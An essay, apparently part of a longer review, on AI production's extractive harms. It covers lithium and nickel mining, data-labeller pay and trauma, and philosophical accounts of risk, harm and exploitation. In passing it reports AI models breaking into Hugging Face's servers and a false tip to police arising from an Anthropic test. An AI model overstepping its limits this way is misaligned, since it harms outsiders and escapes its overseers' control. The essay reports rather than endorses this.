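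To show that the harms stay where the work is done while the gains go elsewhere, researchers need evidence from both workers and AI companies, and they have much more from workers. Workers can report their wages and unpaid hours, but AI companies keep their gains from a particular batch of labels confidential and might struggle to calculate them. The companies' enormous valuations don't show how much they gained from the labels, because those valuations also reflect chips, research and investors' hopes.

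Even if all this is true, the division may not be unjust. Countries with cheap labour routinely export labour-intensive goods, and many economists would expect both sides to gain. A critic has to say what a fair division would look like. Tubaro's standard is that AI producers should cover the full social costs of the people and natural resources they use. That is demanding, but it has the advantage of ruling out unpaid costs rather than every unequal bargain. Another argument is that the division is unjust because colonial rule helped put one side in a weak position. This works better for Madagascar and France, its former ruler, than for Argentina and the United States. Whether a job can harm people who prefer it to their alternatives is a further question.

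### How extraction differs from low pay, pollution and externalities

Low pay and pollution can occur without extraction. A bakery that barely breaks even may pay its staff badly, but nobody is getting rich from their work. A factory may poison a town's river while all its profits stay in the town. This may be a serious injustice within the town, but the gains have not gone elsewhere.

Harm can be an externality without being extraction, or the reverse. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was an externality because it placed a burden on people who had no say in Anthropic's test, but it was not extraction because the police were not supplying Anthropic with anything. Low pay that a data worker agreed to does not fit "externality" well, but it can still be extraction.

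Extraction therefore involves both harming people or land and transferring the benefits elsewhere. A mine that polluted a valley but gave most of its profits to the people living there would not be extractive in this sense, but it would still pollute, so ending extraction would not end every harm.

"Elsewhere" could mean another country or other companies in the same country. In France, Tubaro and colleagues found people doing poorly paid data tasks for mostly French clients. The gains stay in France but go to other companies and their owners. It seems reasonable to count such cases as extraction if the pay leaves costs for others to cover, although most writers on extraction have flows between countries in mind.

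### The dual footprint

Tubaro introduced the "dual footprint" partly because "extraction" is hard to observe or measure. Footprints began in the 1990s as an accounting method. The ecological footprint added up all the land needed to supply a population and absorb its waste. Researchers later made similar calculations for carbon, water and raw materials, following goods through international trade to the final buyer. In 2014 Moana Simas and colleagues did the same for "bad labour", which included child labour, forced labour and damage to workers' health. They found that more than half of the bad labour behind consumption in richer regions took place in poorer ones.

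The dual footprint is AI's total impact on the natural and social surroundings that supply the resources for making and using it. Tubaro uses the concept to map which people bear which impacts and where they live, rather than to calculate a number like a carbon footprint, because official statistics have no clear category for AI or data work. The article draws on published research and official data rather than new measurements.

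Tubaro applies it to two countries that export both minerals and data work.

| | Argentina | Madagascar |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals studied | Lithium | Nickel and cobalt |
| Buyers of the minerals | United States | Japan and South Korea |
| Buyers of the data work | Mainly United States | Mainly France |
| Typical data worker | Graduate with another job, working through a platform | Recent graduate employed by a small local firm |
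| Who covers costs that the pay does not | The worker's main employer | The worker's family |

Argentina holds about a fifth of the world's known lithium resources and is the second-largest exporter of lithium to the United States. Lithium goes into the rechargeable batteries of most electronic devices. Argentina mostly sells it raw, because economic instability has discouraged the investment needed to process it at home. This exposes the country to swings in the price, which has been falling since 2022. Argentina also had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022, though that count is not limited to lithium.

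Argentinian data workers want dollars, and they can get a better exchange rate than the official one by taking payment through digital wallets or cryptocurrencies and changing the money on unofficial markets. Platform work pays little and comes without social protection, so most workers keep a main job in the local economy. Tubaro argues that the platforms are free-riding on local employers, whose benefits and job security let people take on the extra work. Some of the money may also go untaxed. Tubaro acknowledges that Argentina gains mining infrastructure and access to hard currency.

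The free-riding charge is somewhat unconvincing in this case. An employee who drives a taxi at weekends also relies on health insurance from a weekday job, and few people would say that the passengers are exploiting the employer. The charge is more convincing when workers have no other job to rely on.

In Madagascar, expensive internet access keeps most data workers from working at home for international platforms, so they work in the offices of local firms, which sell data services alongside call-centre work and data entry. Nine in ten are under 35. They have little prospect of promotion because French clients keep control of the work or give supervisory jobs to contractors in North Africa. Many hope to emigrate or find a better job, but richer countries' immigration rules and a stagnant local economy make both difficult. In the meantime their families support them, often by housing them.

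Tubaro concludes that the industry is unsustainable because it fails to maintain the conditions of its own production. The Malagasy case supports this well if it means that the industry depends on contributions from unpaid people. But it doesn't follow that the industry will break down. Families can support underpaid graduates for a long time, and a buyer who runs out of cheap workers in one country can try another.

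Tubaro also complains that most AI ethics overlooks these harms, citing a 2019 review of ethics guidelines that found little about the environment or underpaid data workers. The complaint applies better to guidelines than to research. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on the risks of general-purpose AI models and listed unjust extraction of labour and natural resources among the prominent topics, though bias and discrimination attracted a particularly large share of the papers. It argued that governments had concentrated on catastrophic risks at meetings such as Britain's AI Safety Summit, while paying too little attention to harms that researchers had already documented.

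### The Ambatovy mine

Madagascar's nickel and cobalt come mostly from Ambatovy, one of the largest mines of its kind in the world. A joint venture between a Japanese and a South Korean company runs the mine, which is the largest foreign investment Madagascar has ever received. In 2023, East Asian countries bought about two thirds of the country's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports.

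The best evidence that gains from mining leave Madagascar comes from the national accounts. In 2021, mining brought in 32.2% of the country's export income but only 1.07% of government revenue, according to figures Tubaro takes from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. The figures cover all mining, and a country can benefit in ways other than tax. But mining also creates few jobs and buys little from local businesses, and it made up only 4.8% of the economy. The low revenue is partly the government's choice, because it offers mining companies favourable tax treatment to attract them, though a very poor country competing for investment may have few alternatives.

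Bargaining power depends on information as well as money. Almost half of Madagascar's people do not know how large the country's mineral wealth is, so they can hardly demand a better share of it. The elite know more but believe foreign companies are too powerful for local people to benefit.

The harm to people living near the mine is documented less precisely than where the gains go. Tubaro cites an investigation by Transparency International's branch in Madagascar as evidence that mining has hurt nearby communities, particularly around Ambatovy, and reports concern for the island's unique animals and plants. Tubaro does not say how many people have lost land, income or health, or separate the mine's effects from those of the country's long economic decline. Madagascar has promised better environmental monitoring and more open contracts, but has made limited progress so far.

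### What surveys of data workers show

Data work is better documented. The broadest recent survey is from Fairwork (2025), a project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates online work platforms. Its researchers scored 16 platforms out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. They read the platforms' terms, asked managers for evidence and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Five platforms scored 7 or 8, and eight scored 2 or less.

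These totals make the platforms that matter most to AI look better than they are, because the high scorers mainly offer translation and other freelance work. Platforms known for data labelling and similar small tasks did badly. Appen scored 3, Remotasks 2 and Clickworker 1, while Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers scored zero.

Fairwork awards a point only when it finds clear evidence that a platform meets the standard, so a score of zero does not prove that the platform treats workers badly. High scores can also be misleading. The Egyptian platform Elharefa rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its policies, but Fairwork concedes that somebody still has to check whether its workers benefit.

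The workers' survey answers depend less on what platforms put in writing. Of those surveyed, 31.2% had at some point not been paid for their work, and 38% had been paid late. Online work was the main source of income for 58%, but only 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time. Fairwork does not present the sample as representative. It surveyed up to 70 people on each global platform, whatever the platform's size, and the percentages combine data workers with translators and designers.

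One worker's story connects the survey to Tubaro's argument about families. A Peruvian graduate whom Fairwork calls Alejandra worked for Appen for six to nine hours a day, hoping to earn $10 to $15, but some days she made only $1 to $3. In April 2023 she had a retinal tear that needed laser surgery at $300 a session. She could pay for one session, and her parents helped with two more. She earned nothing during the two months she was unable to work. The account doesn't show whether long hours at a screen caused the injury. But the job had no sick pay, and her parents covered part of the cost, much as Malagasy parents do by providing housing.

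Tubaro and colleagues studied fewer places in more depth. In 2018 and 2019 they collected 908 questionnaires and held 92 interviews in France. Between 2020 and 2022 they collected 294 questionnaires in Madagascar, interviewed 215 people (180 of them workers) and observed four companies. A survey of Spanish-speaking workers, with Venezuela as its main case, produced 2,428 questionnaires and 58 interviews.

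The French workers mostly did small tasks alone at home, and more than two thirds had another job. Malagasy workers had offices, colleagues, employment contracts and pay similar to that of other outsourcing work in the country, but the contracts were often short and wages came late. Venezuelans did the worst-paid tasks, such as solving captchas (the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots) for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. Many took such work because inflation had made local wages nearly worthless. One platform temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects, partly because of complaints about quality. The researchers blame power cuts, slow connections and old computers for the quality problems.

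Tubaro and colleagues conclude that the lack of an employment contract is not the root of the problem, because the Malagasy workers had contracts and still fared poorly. They attribute the disadvantage to workers' exclusion from the companies that make the profits. Their evidence supports the claim about contracts better than it supports their explanation for the disadvantage. If Malagasy data workers earn about as much as others in local outsourcing, Madagascar's poverty could explain their low pay, regardless of AI companies' profits. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot strictly compare countries because their methods differed between them. Nearly all their material predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so it cannot show how the boom that followed changed the work.

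Pay may also be low because the workers are hidden. Some French shops had "smart" cameras that were supposed to detect shoplifters automatically, but workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the pictures and spotting the shoplifters themselves. Tubaro and colleagues argue that society undervalues such work because companies present it as automation. Customers who don't know about the workers also can't easily insist that they be paid fairly.

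### Psychological harm

Workers complain about more than low pay. In May 2025 the human rights organisation Equidem published *Scroll. Click. Suffer*, an investigation of data labellers and content moderators, who review material that users post online. It draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, who described post-traumatic stress, substance dependence and punishment for speaking out.

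Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite a smaller figure from an Equidem survey of 76 workers, which recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including depression and panic attacks. The survey covered Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, so the 76 may be part of the larger group. One person can report several incidents, so fewer than 60 workers may have been harmed. Because the sample was not random, the figures don't show how common such harm is among data workers generally.

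The workers' connection to AI varies. According to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of Equidem's investigation, 42 of the 113 workers worked for subcontractors of Meta, 24 for subcontractors of TikTok's owner ByteDance and 17 for subcontractors of OpenAI. Moderators' decisions can help train software that detects harmful posts, but much of their work would be necessary even without AI, so Equidem's findings are partly evidence about social media.

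Some of the details also need checking. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), a commentary by one of Equidem's investigators, a Colombian moderator described reviewing 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. These figures show how little time the moderator had to judge each case, but even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes. The figures alone do not account for a full day's work, though the moderator may have had other duties or the cases may have arrived unevenly.

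The companies dispute the findings. Meta told Equidem that it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock support from trained practitioners, while OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Meta's answer and the workers' complaints could both be accurate, because a support service can be of little use to someone who fears dismissal for using it. OpenAI's answer directly contradicts the complaints, and outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the company's investigation.

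### Testimony from Kenya

Some of the most detailed recent accounts come from Kenyan workers. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had about 800 members in October 2025. That month its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, described to AFP (2025) outlining the wounds of dead people in photographs to train an AI system to write autopsy reports, and said that nobody had provided mental health support.

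Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, told 404 Media that he labelled pornography, frame by frame, for an AI company for eight hours a day. He then worked a shift pretending to be a sex chatbot for real customers, probably in the United States, switching between male and female personas on instructions from an algorithm. After months of this, Asia had insomnia, post-traumatic stress and sexual problems that affected his marriage. His chatbot work is another case of a person doing work that customers attribute to a machine, and deceiving them contributed to the strain.

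Joan Kinyua, the president, put more emphasis on the lack of any remedy, saying in the February 2026 interview that people could work for a full month, receive nothing and have nobody to complain to. Some worked 18 hours a day. One man moved his children out of a poor district whenever he had work and back again when it ended. Kinyua also claimed that a Kenyan law now lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company behind it. But Du and Okolo mention a Kenyan ruling that allowed moderators to sue a platform over mass layoffs, so the law may be less one-sided than Kinyua described.

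All three are officers of a group that campaigns for data workers. They have reason to choose striking examples, and people content with the job would be less likely to join. But their accounts are specific, and they are speaking publicly in an industry where confidentiality agreements are common. Their accounts are good evidence that such treatment occurs, but not of how often.

A survey by Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, goes some way towards filling the gap. The researchers designed it with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent the questionnaire to its contacts and received 81 replies, nearly all from Kenya. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 56 mentioned low pay, 54 emotional stress and 52 fear of reprisals for speaking up. Of the 56 who disclosed their pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less,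 compared with average earnings of $590 in Kenya. (The paper counts 42, apparently leaving out the five who earned under $100.)

The union's help gave the researchers access to people who might not have trusted outsiders, but it also skewed the sample. Most respondents had already lost or left their jobs, and only three were purely data labellers. Whether the pay seems low also depends on the comparison. Earnings below the national average are poor for a graduate doing distressing work, but some of these workers earned well over $1.50 an hour, more than a Venezuelan captcha-solver could expect for a thousand puzzles.

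WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*, a project with the Data Labelers Association, may provide better figures. It started from the observation that there was little empirical data on what these workers earn. The partners ran the survey while Meta was withdrawing from Kenya, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). The timing matters because a buyer that can leave the country has a bargaining advantage over workers who mostly cannot.

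### Whether the word "extraction" adds anything

A critic could accept all this evidence and still see no need for the word "extraction", since unions have fought low pay and environmental groups have fought pollution without a theory of it. Tubaro partly agrees, calling extraction a generic metaphor that is hard to put into practice and more useful for thinking about large social forces than for describing particular cases.

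The word "extraction" draws attention to where the gains go, which complaints about wages and pollution can leave out. If Ambatovy installed perfect pollution controls, an environmental complaint would lose most of its force, but mining would still provide only about 1% of Madagascar's public revenue. A higher tax on mining would address that problem but would not reduce pollution. People who describe both problems as extraction are at least less likely to think that one remedy is enough.

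The word also links harms that different specialists usually study separately. For example, an economist might study wages in Antananarivo while an ecologist studies forest near the mine. Tubaro's comparison shows that a country can be in a weak position in both markets for some of the same reasons, such as poverty and a need for foreign money.

But the metaphor has drawbacks. Mining removes lithium from the ground, but a worker who labels a picture still has the skill to label another. The work may instead use up health, as in Asia's case, or years in which a graduate could have been building a career. Calling a job extractive also more or less assumes that it is unjust, which is the claim that most needs defending. It is safer to use the word for a pattern of burdens and benefits, then argue separately that the pattern is wrong. The dual footprint makes this easier by identifying who bears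 which burdens, although it will not settle disputes about their size until someone quantifies them.

### Whether the harms belong to AI

The other doubt is whether these are harms of AI at all. Phones and electric cars also need lithium and cobalt, and companies were sending office work to poorer countries long before they needed training data. Tubaro and colleagues themselves stress this continuity and compare AI's value chains with those of consumer electronics and textiles. In Madagascar, data work developed within firms that already ran call centres.

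The objection is strong in the case of minerals. Tubaro cites an estimate by Adrien Berthelot and colleagues that running one generative AI service for a year requires minerals and metals equivalent to those in 5,659 smartphones. Manufacturers sell more than a billion smartphones a year. Larger services would need more, but almost all of the material in the estimate was in users' own devices and in web servers, which people would need for other purposes anyway. Ambatovy would very probably stay open even if AI companies stopped buying hardware.

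AI may become a larger part of the problem. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue that AI differs from computing in general because its demand for computation is growing much faster. They cite a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could account for about 70% of data-centre capacity by 2030. AI companies would then be major buyers of servers, but still only one group of buyers of nickel or cobalt. It would be fair to hold them responsible for the damage in proportion to their purchases, but nobody has calculated their share for Ambatovy.

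The objection is much weaker for data work. Kanyugi traced wounds for pay to provide examples for an AI system, and Kenyan workers classified disturbing text to help train ChatGPT's safety filter. These tasks would not exist without AI. The outsourcing methods and the poverty that makes people accept the work are both older than AI, but a company that uses old methods for a new purpose is still responsible for what it asks people to do. Content moderation falls in between, because social media companies would need it even if the decisions were never used to train a model.

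## Whether a risk is a harm, and whether paid work can be one

Even when an AI company has clearly caused a danger or a burden, it may not have harmed anyone. OpenAI's models clearly harmed Hugging Face by breaking into its servers. But most of what worries safety researchers has not happened, and it seems odd to say that a catastrophe that never occurred harmed people. The difficulty for ethics researchers is that many data workers took their jobs because the alternatives were worse, so it is not obvious that the jobs harmed them.

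### Two accounts of harm

According to the counterfactual account, an event harms a person who would have been better off without it. The account is morally neutral, so a falling branch can harm a baker, as can a competitor who wins the baker's customers by selling better bread.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg instead defined harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something in which a person has a stake. Some interests depend on a person's plans, such as becoming famous. Others, which Feinberg called welfare interests, are things people need whatever their plans, such as health, physical safety and some freedom from coercion. In the sense that matters most for blame, the setback also has to be wrongful. The baker suffered a setback, but the competitor did nothing wrong, so the baker was not harmed in this sense.

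The counterfactual account has a well-known weakness that matters in a competitive industry. Suppose a company's model causes a disaster that a rival's model would otherwise have caused at the same moment. The victims would have been no better off if the company had held back, so the account implausibly implies that the company did not harm them. It has the same implausible implication for a firm that injures its workers when another firm would have injured them just as badly.

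*What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a version of a newer account, on which an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off. This version uses a historical baseline, which roughly means comparing people with how they were before the event. The victims of the disaster were fine the day before, so the company did harm them. But this baseline offers little help to a critic of low pay, because someone who was unemployed before taking a badly paid job has probably gained from it.

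### Whether pure risk harms anyone

*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe 2021) introduces the idea of a *pure risk*, which does not lead to injury and which the person exposed to it knows nothing about. In its example, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth plausibly wronged Adam, but philosophers disagree about whether she also harmed him.

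Much of the public's experience of AI falls outside this definition. People who lie awake worrying about what a company is training have already suffered an ordinary harm, and so has a hospital that pays for extra security. The pure case of risk is a dangerous model that nobody outside the company ever heard of and that never hurt anyone.

Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) argued that a risk of this kind can itself be a harm, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks and whoever imposes one sets that interest back. Other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of injury, just as they prefer to have a chance of a prize. If unmet preferences are bad for people, being at risk is bad for them, even if they escape injury and never learn of the risk. Finkelstein meant objective risk, roughly how often conduct of that type leads to injury, whatever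 anyone believes about it.

If this is right, a company that secretly trains a dangerous model does a small harm to a great many people even when nothing goes wrong. But the argument is hard to apply to AI because nobody has records of how often a new kind of model causes a catastrophe, so estimates of that chance are mostly degrees of belief.

As an objection to counting risk as a harm, Stephen Perry argues in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) that the interest in avoiding risk derives from a more basic interest in avoiding injury, and that only setbacks to basic interests are harms. Similarly, someone who wants a dry Saturday only because of a picnic doesn't benefit from the sunshine if the host cancels. Finkelstein's defenders could answer that some people want safety for its own sake. But then risk would harm only those people, and it would be strange if the case against drunk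 driving depended on whether the pedestrian was one of them.

Rowe objects that if a risk harms someone, it must do so at some particular time. In his example, Beth connects a lottery machine holding twenty balls to a gun pointed at Adam, which will fire if ball 13 comes out. There is no risk before Beth switches the machine on, and none after a ball has come out, because Adam is then either shot or safe. Any harm from the risk must therefore occur while the balls are tumbling. But if a perfect predictor knew that ball 13 would not come out, a guardian of Adam's interests who also knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine, so the tumbling seems to do Adam no harm. To the reply that real guardians lack such knowledge, Rowe answers that the risk has then become a matter of belief, and someone's belief cannot set back Adam's interests.

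The lottery machine example shows convincingly that people pay to remove risks because they want to avoid injuries. It is less decisive against someone who thinks safety is valuable in itself, since that person would deny that the guardian's price measures everything Adam has at stake. But Rowe's argument about belief makes it harder to call AI risk a harm, because the available estimates of that risk express beliefs.

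Counting a risk as a harm can also lead to double counting. Suppose two people each break a leg, one after facing a 40% risk and the other after facing a 10% risk. If a broken leg counts as a loss of 100 and a risk counts as its expected loss, the totals are 140 and 110, although the injuries are identical. Finkelstein's solution is that the injury, once it occurs, absorbs the harm of the risk, so both people lose 100. But then the fracture itself adds 60 to one person's losses and 90 to the other's, which is strange because the fractures are identical.

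Most philosophers seem to agree with the critics. Even Zhou (2024), who defends an account based on people's desires in *Undesirably risky affairs*, calls that account widely unpopular. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* takes the middle position that risk is sometimes harmful, but in too few cases to explain in general why imposing it is wrong.

### Wronging people without injuring them

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, makes a narrower claim than Finkelstein. It concerns risks that someone imposes on others without their consent and in order to harm them. In one example, a daughter aims a gun at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a passing car blocks her view and she never fires. Placani argues that the mother is still worse off, because her daughter treated her as a target and so denied her equal moral worth, which sets back her interest in dignity.

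This argument would cover a thief who steals a model's weights to build a weapon and fails, but it does not obviously cover an AI developer, who presumably hopes that nobody will get hurt. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks, the kinds a careless developer is most likely to impose, may also offend against dignity, but does not work out which ones do. Rowe adds that shooting at someone would be just as much of an insult if the gun, unknown to the shooter, held only a blank. The wrong then lies in the attempt, whether or not there was any real chance of injury.

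In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek explains how a risk can be a harm in terms of autonomy. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from someone who goes another way. If people need a good range of acceptable options to direct their own lives, a risk can reduce their autonomy without affecting their bodies or property. Oberdiek calls this a non-material harm. Someone who wouldn't call it a harm could still accept that whoever laid the trap wronged people without injuring them.

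Placani objects that it is also wrong to shoot at a person in a coma, who has no choices to lose. The survivor of an attempted murder would hardly complain that the bullet had limited where they could safely step.

A secret AI model can take away people's options even if they carry on as before, because those who don't know about a danger cannot protect themselves from it, for example by fixing vulnerable software or pressing their government to act. Oberdiek's view therefore helps to explain METR's complaint that secrecy exposes the public to risk without its knowledge or consent. The explanation works better for cyberattacks than for a company losing control of a model, because most individuals could do very little to protect themselves from a loss of control.

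Smith, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, asks which right pure risk infringes if it harms nobody. A right against all risk would be too broad, because even careful drivers put pedestrians in some danger. The right would have to depend on how large the risk is, what it is for, and what precautions the person imposing it has taken. Safety researchers already spend much of their time on these questions. They can do so without first proving that risk is harm, just as governments ban drunk driving without claiming that every drunk driver has hurt someone.

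Whether a risk counts as a harm makes more difference to compensation. Negligence law gives people nothing for mere exposure to risk. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023, a different Perry) challenges that rule. Paying everyone exposed could be very expensive. If a court valued a life at $10 million, each person exposed to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would be owed $1,000. For a million people, that would come to $1 billion, even if all of them survived.

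Pre-deployment process risk is therefore best understood as a chance of harm, and exposing people to it can wrong them. Safety researchers who call the risk itself a harm commit themselves to a disputed theory they don't need.

### Whether a job can harm someone who prefers it

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) separates harmful exploitation, such as coercive sex trafficking, from exploitation that leaves both sides better off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer made the second kind famous with cases like someone selling a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. The hiker would rather pay than die, even though the price seems outrageous.

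A badly paid job can have the same structure. *The Exploitation of Work* (2016) describes the puzzling cases as those where workers accept poor pay, very long hours or unsafe conditions without being forced, coerced or deceived, and are better off than they would otherwise have been. On the counterfactual account, such a job does not harm them.

Paid work can leave workers better off than having no job but worse off than a fair deal would. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an hour of work is worth $10 to an employer, and the worker needs $2 an hour to subsist, so the deal creates a surplus of $8. If the employer pays $3, the worker gets $1 of the surplus and the employer gets $7. The worker is then $1 an hour better off than with no job, but $3 worse off than with an equal split, which would mean a wage of $6. Wertheimer thought that it hardly matters which comparison we use to define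 "harm", because the moral verdict is the same. The choice may matter in politics, though, since people who hear that a job harms workers may conclude that it should be abolished, when the workers want a raise.

An equal split of the surplus can't be the general test of fairness. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, they get 99.9% of the surplus from the bottle of water, and by that test they would be exploiting the seller.

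Wertheimer's test compares the price paid with the price people would agree on in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town near famine, because that was the going rate there, but could not fairly charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor. Data work in Madagascar looks more like the corn sale than the anchor sale. Wages are low for nearly everyone in Antananarivo, so a French client who pays the local rate is not singling out one desperate person. By Wertheimer's test, the client may not be exploiting anyone unless a handful of buyers are holding the rate down.

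Other theories set a stricter standard. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that people who profit from a deal should make sure it meets the other side's basic needs. Malagasy wages that leave graduates dependent on their parents' housing would probably fail that test. The test is harder to apply to a platform worker who does ten minutes of labelling for each of thirty clients, since no single client could be expected to cover a living. For Hillel Steiner, a deal is exploitative if one side gets less because of an earlier injustice. That makes the colonial argument about Madagascar and France precise, but someone would have to show how much colonial rule has lowered today's wages.

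### The comparison with no deal

Wertheimer also named an argument against blaming the employer at all, the *nonworseness claim*. It holds that making a deal with someone cannot be morally worse than having no dealings with them, provided that the deal benefits both sides, both enter it voluntarily, and it has no bad effects on anyone else. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, points out that Wertheimer rejected the claim, but it has proved hard to refute.

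*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates 2022) gives the example of two electronics companies, one that uses sweatshops in China and one that uses automated factories in California. The same comparison can be made in AI. One company pays people in Nairobi a low wage to label data, and another has a model do the labelling and pays nobody in Nairobi. Critics condemn the first company and ignore the second, although only the first has done anything for workers in Kenya.

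A familiar reply to the nonworseness claim is that people can have duties within a relationship they were free not to enter. Nobody has to marry, but a husband has to treat his wife fairly. Defenders of the claim answer that marriage, unlike employment, is special.

Kates tries to avoid that answer with an argument about who makes the product. If you bake a cake alone, you may offer your neighbour as small a slice as you like. But if you own the oven and the ingredients and need your neighbour to do the baking, the cake belongs to both of you. Your freedom to ask somebody else does not entitle you to decide how much of the cake your neighbour gets. Kates thinks defenders of the claim wrongly treat wages as a gift, when workers are receiving part of something they helped to make.

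This is a good reply to the idea that any wage above zero is generous. It also fits data work, because the labels help make the model. But it shows only that workers are owed some share, and it is hard to say what share of a language model belongs to someone who compared a few thousand of its answers. A labeller on a fixed wage should get paid even if the model fails, which might justify a smaller share than investors receive.

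Another reply is to deny that the employer was free not to hire these workers. *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation* (2020), a response to Faraci, suggests that employers can have a duty to hire badly off people rather than better-off ones, and to pay them a non-exploitative wage. If so, a company that escaped criticism by moving its labelling from Nairobi to a rich country would also have done something wrong. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians similarly suggests that if exploitation is no worse than neglect, neglect may be worse than people assume.

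*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many standard cases of exploitation have given morally valid consent, and that if such consent changes what others are morally allowed to do to them, those cases are not wrong. The paper accepts this conclusion, which most critics of low pay would resist.

The cake argument seems the most useful of these replies for AI. But even if it succeeds, it shows that low pay can wrong workers, not that they would be better off without the job. Like pure risk, low pay may wrong people whom the counterfactual account does not count as harmed.

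### Trauma, unpaid work and pollution

The nonworseness claim protects only deals that meet all its conditions, and several of the worst costs of AI production fail them.

If a recruiter hides the fact that a job involves violent or sexual material, the worker has not meaningfully agreed to that job. Trauma from the work may also leave the worker worse off overall. Suppose a moderator earns $500 a month for a year instead of $300 elsewhere, a gain of $2,400, and then becomes too ill to work for nine months. At $300 a month, the lost earnings come to $2,700, so taking the better-paid job leaves the moderator $300 worse off, not counting the suffering or the cost of treatment.

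The case is harder if a worker knew the job involved disturbing images and took it anyway. People are bad at predicting how they will react to months of such images, so even an honest warning may not give them a realistic idea of the danger. But if the worker understood the danger and was still better off overall for taking the job, it is again unclear whether the job harmed them.

Unpaid work is a simpler case, because the people in Fairwork's survey who went unpaid had agreed to work for money, and the employer broke the agreement.

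Pollution fails the condition about other people. A family living downstream of a mine has made no deal with the mining company, and the fact that the miners are glad of their jobs does not answer the family's complaint. On both the counterfactual account and Feinberg's, a company that wrongfully poisons their water harms them. It is less clear that an AI company harms them by buying hardware, because the mine would probably operate without its purchases. The counterfactual account has a problem whenever many buyers together sustain an activity that no single buyer could stop, because it implies that none of them harms anyone by buying.

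The burden on workers' parents is open to doubt, because Malagasy parents who house a badly paid graduate might have to support an unemployed one even more. The job may well have helped them compared with no job, so their complaint, like the worker's, has to be that the deal was unfair.

### Three imaginary cases

Real cases usually mix danger with extraction. The following three are invented illustrations that keep them apart.

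Suppose a company trains a model that could help a novice make a deadly virus. It stores the only copy on an isolated computer, never uses it, and deletes it a month later. Nobody steals the model, and nobody outside the company learns that it existed. Everyone involved in making it is well paid, and the electricity is clean. On the counterfactual account, the company harmed nobody. Finkelstein would say that it did harm people if there was a real chance of theft. Whether the company wronged anyone depends on how likely theft was, how good the security was, and what the company hoped to gain. Deleting the model ended the danger, but it did not make taking the risk reasonable.

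Another company builds an equally dangerous model, again with good wages, full sick pay, clean power and minerals from a mine whose neighbours share the profits. It then uses the model every day on computers connected to the internet. An ethics researcher looking for extraction would find little to criticise, but the model is as dangerous as it would be if the company had treated everyone badly, and it could harm the well-paid labellers too.

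*The harmless model.* A third company makes software that reads handwritten addresses on envelopes. To train it, the company hires people under false pretences, mixes violent pictures into their work, threatens those who complain, and withholds their last month's pay. The software could not endanger anyone and would pass any test for dangerous capabilities. The workers have still been harmed on every account discussed here, and deleting the software would not undo the harm.

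If the handwriting software never makes any money, it is debatable whether the company exploited its workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this question about a sweatshop whose products turn out to be worthless, since it is unclear whether an exploiter must benefit or only intend to. Extractive harm, as defined here, requires most of the benefit to go elsewhere, so a project with no benefits would not qualify. The workers would be just as traumatised, which is a reason not to use "extraction" as the only name for harm done during production.

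### Comparing a small chance of disaster with certain deaths

Suppose a regulator can prevent only one of two things: a 1 in 10,000 chance that a dangerous model will kill a million people, or a production process that will certainly kill 100. These numbers are invented for illustration. The expected loss is 100 deaths in both cases, since 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100.

| | 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths | 100 certain deaths |
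|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 99.99% | 0% |
| Worst outcome | 1,000,000 deaths | 100 deaths |
| Each person's risk, if the same million people share it equally | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Expected loss gives every life the same weight, whether the person works in a mine or lives on a different continent from the laboratory. It also guards against the common mistakes of ignoring a disaster because it is unlikely and ignoring 100 deaths because a million would be worse. It works well for repeated decisions. If companies took the gamble 10,000 times, independently, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one disaster, and the expected total toll would be a million deaths, the same as from 10,000 rounds of the certain process.

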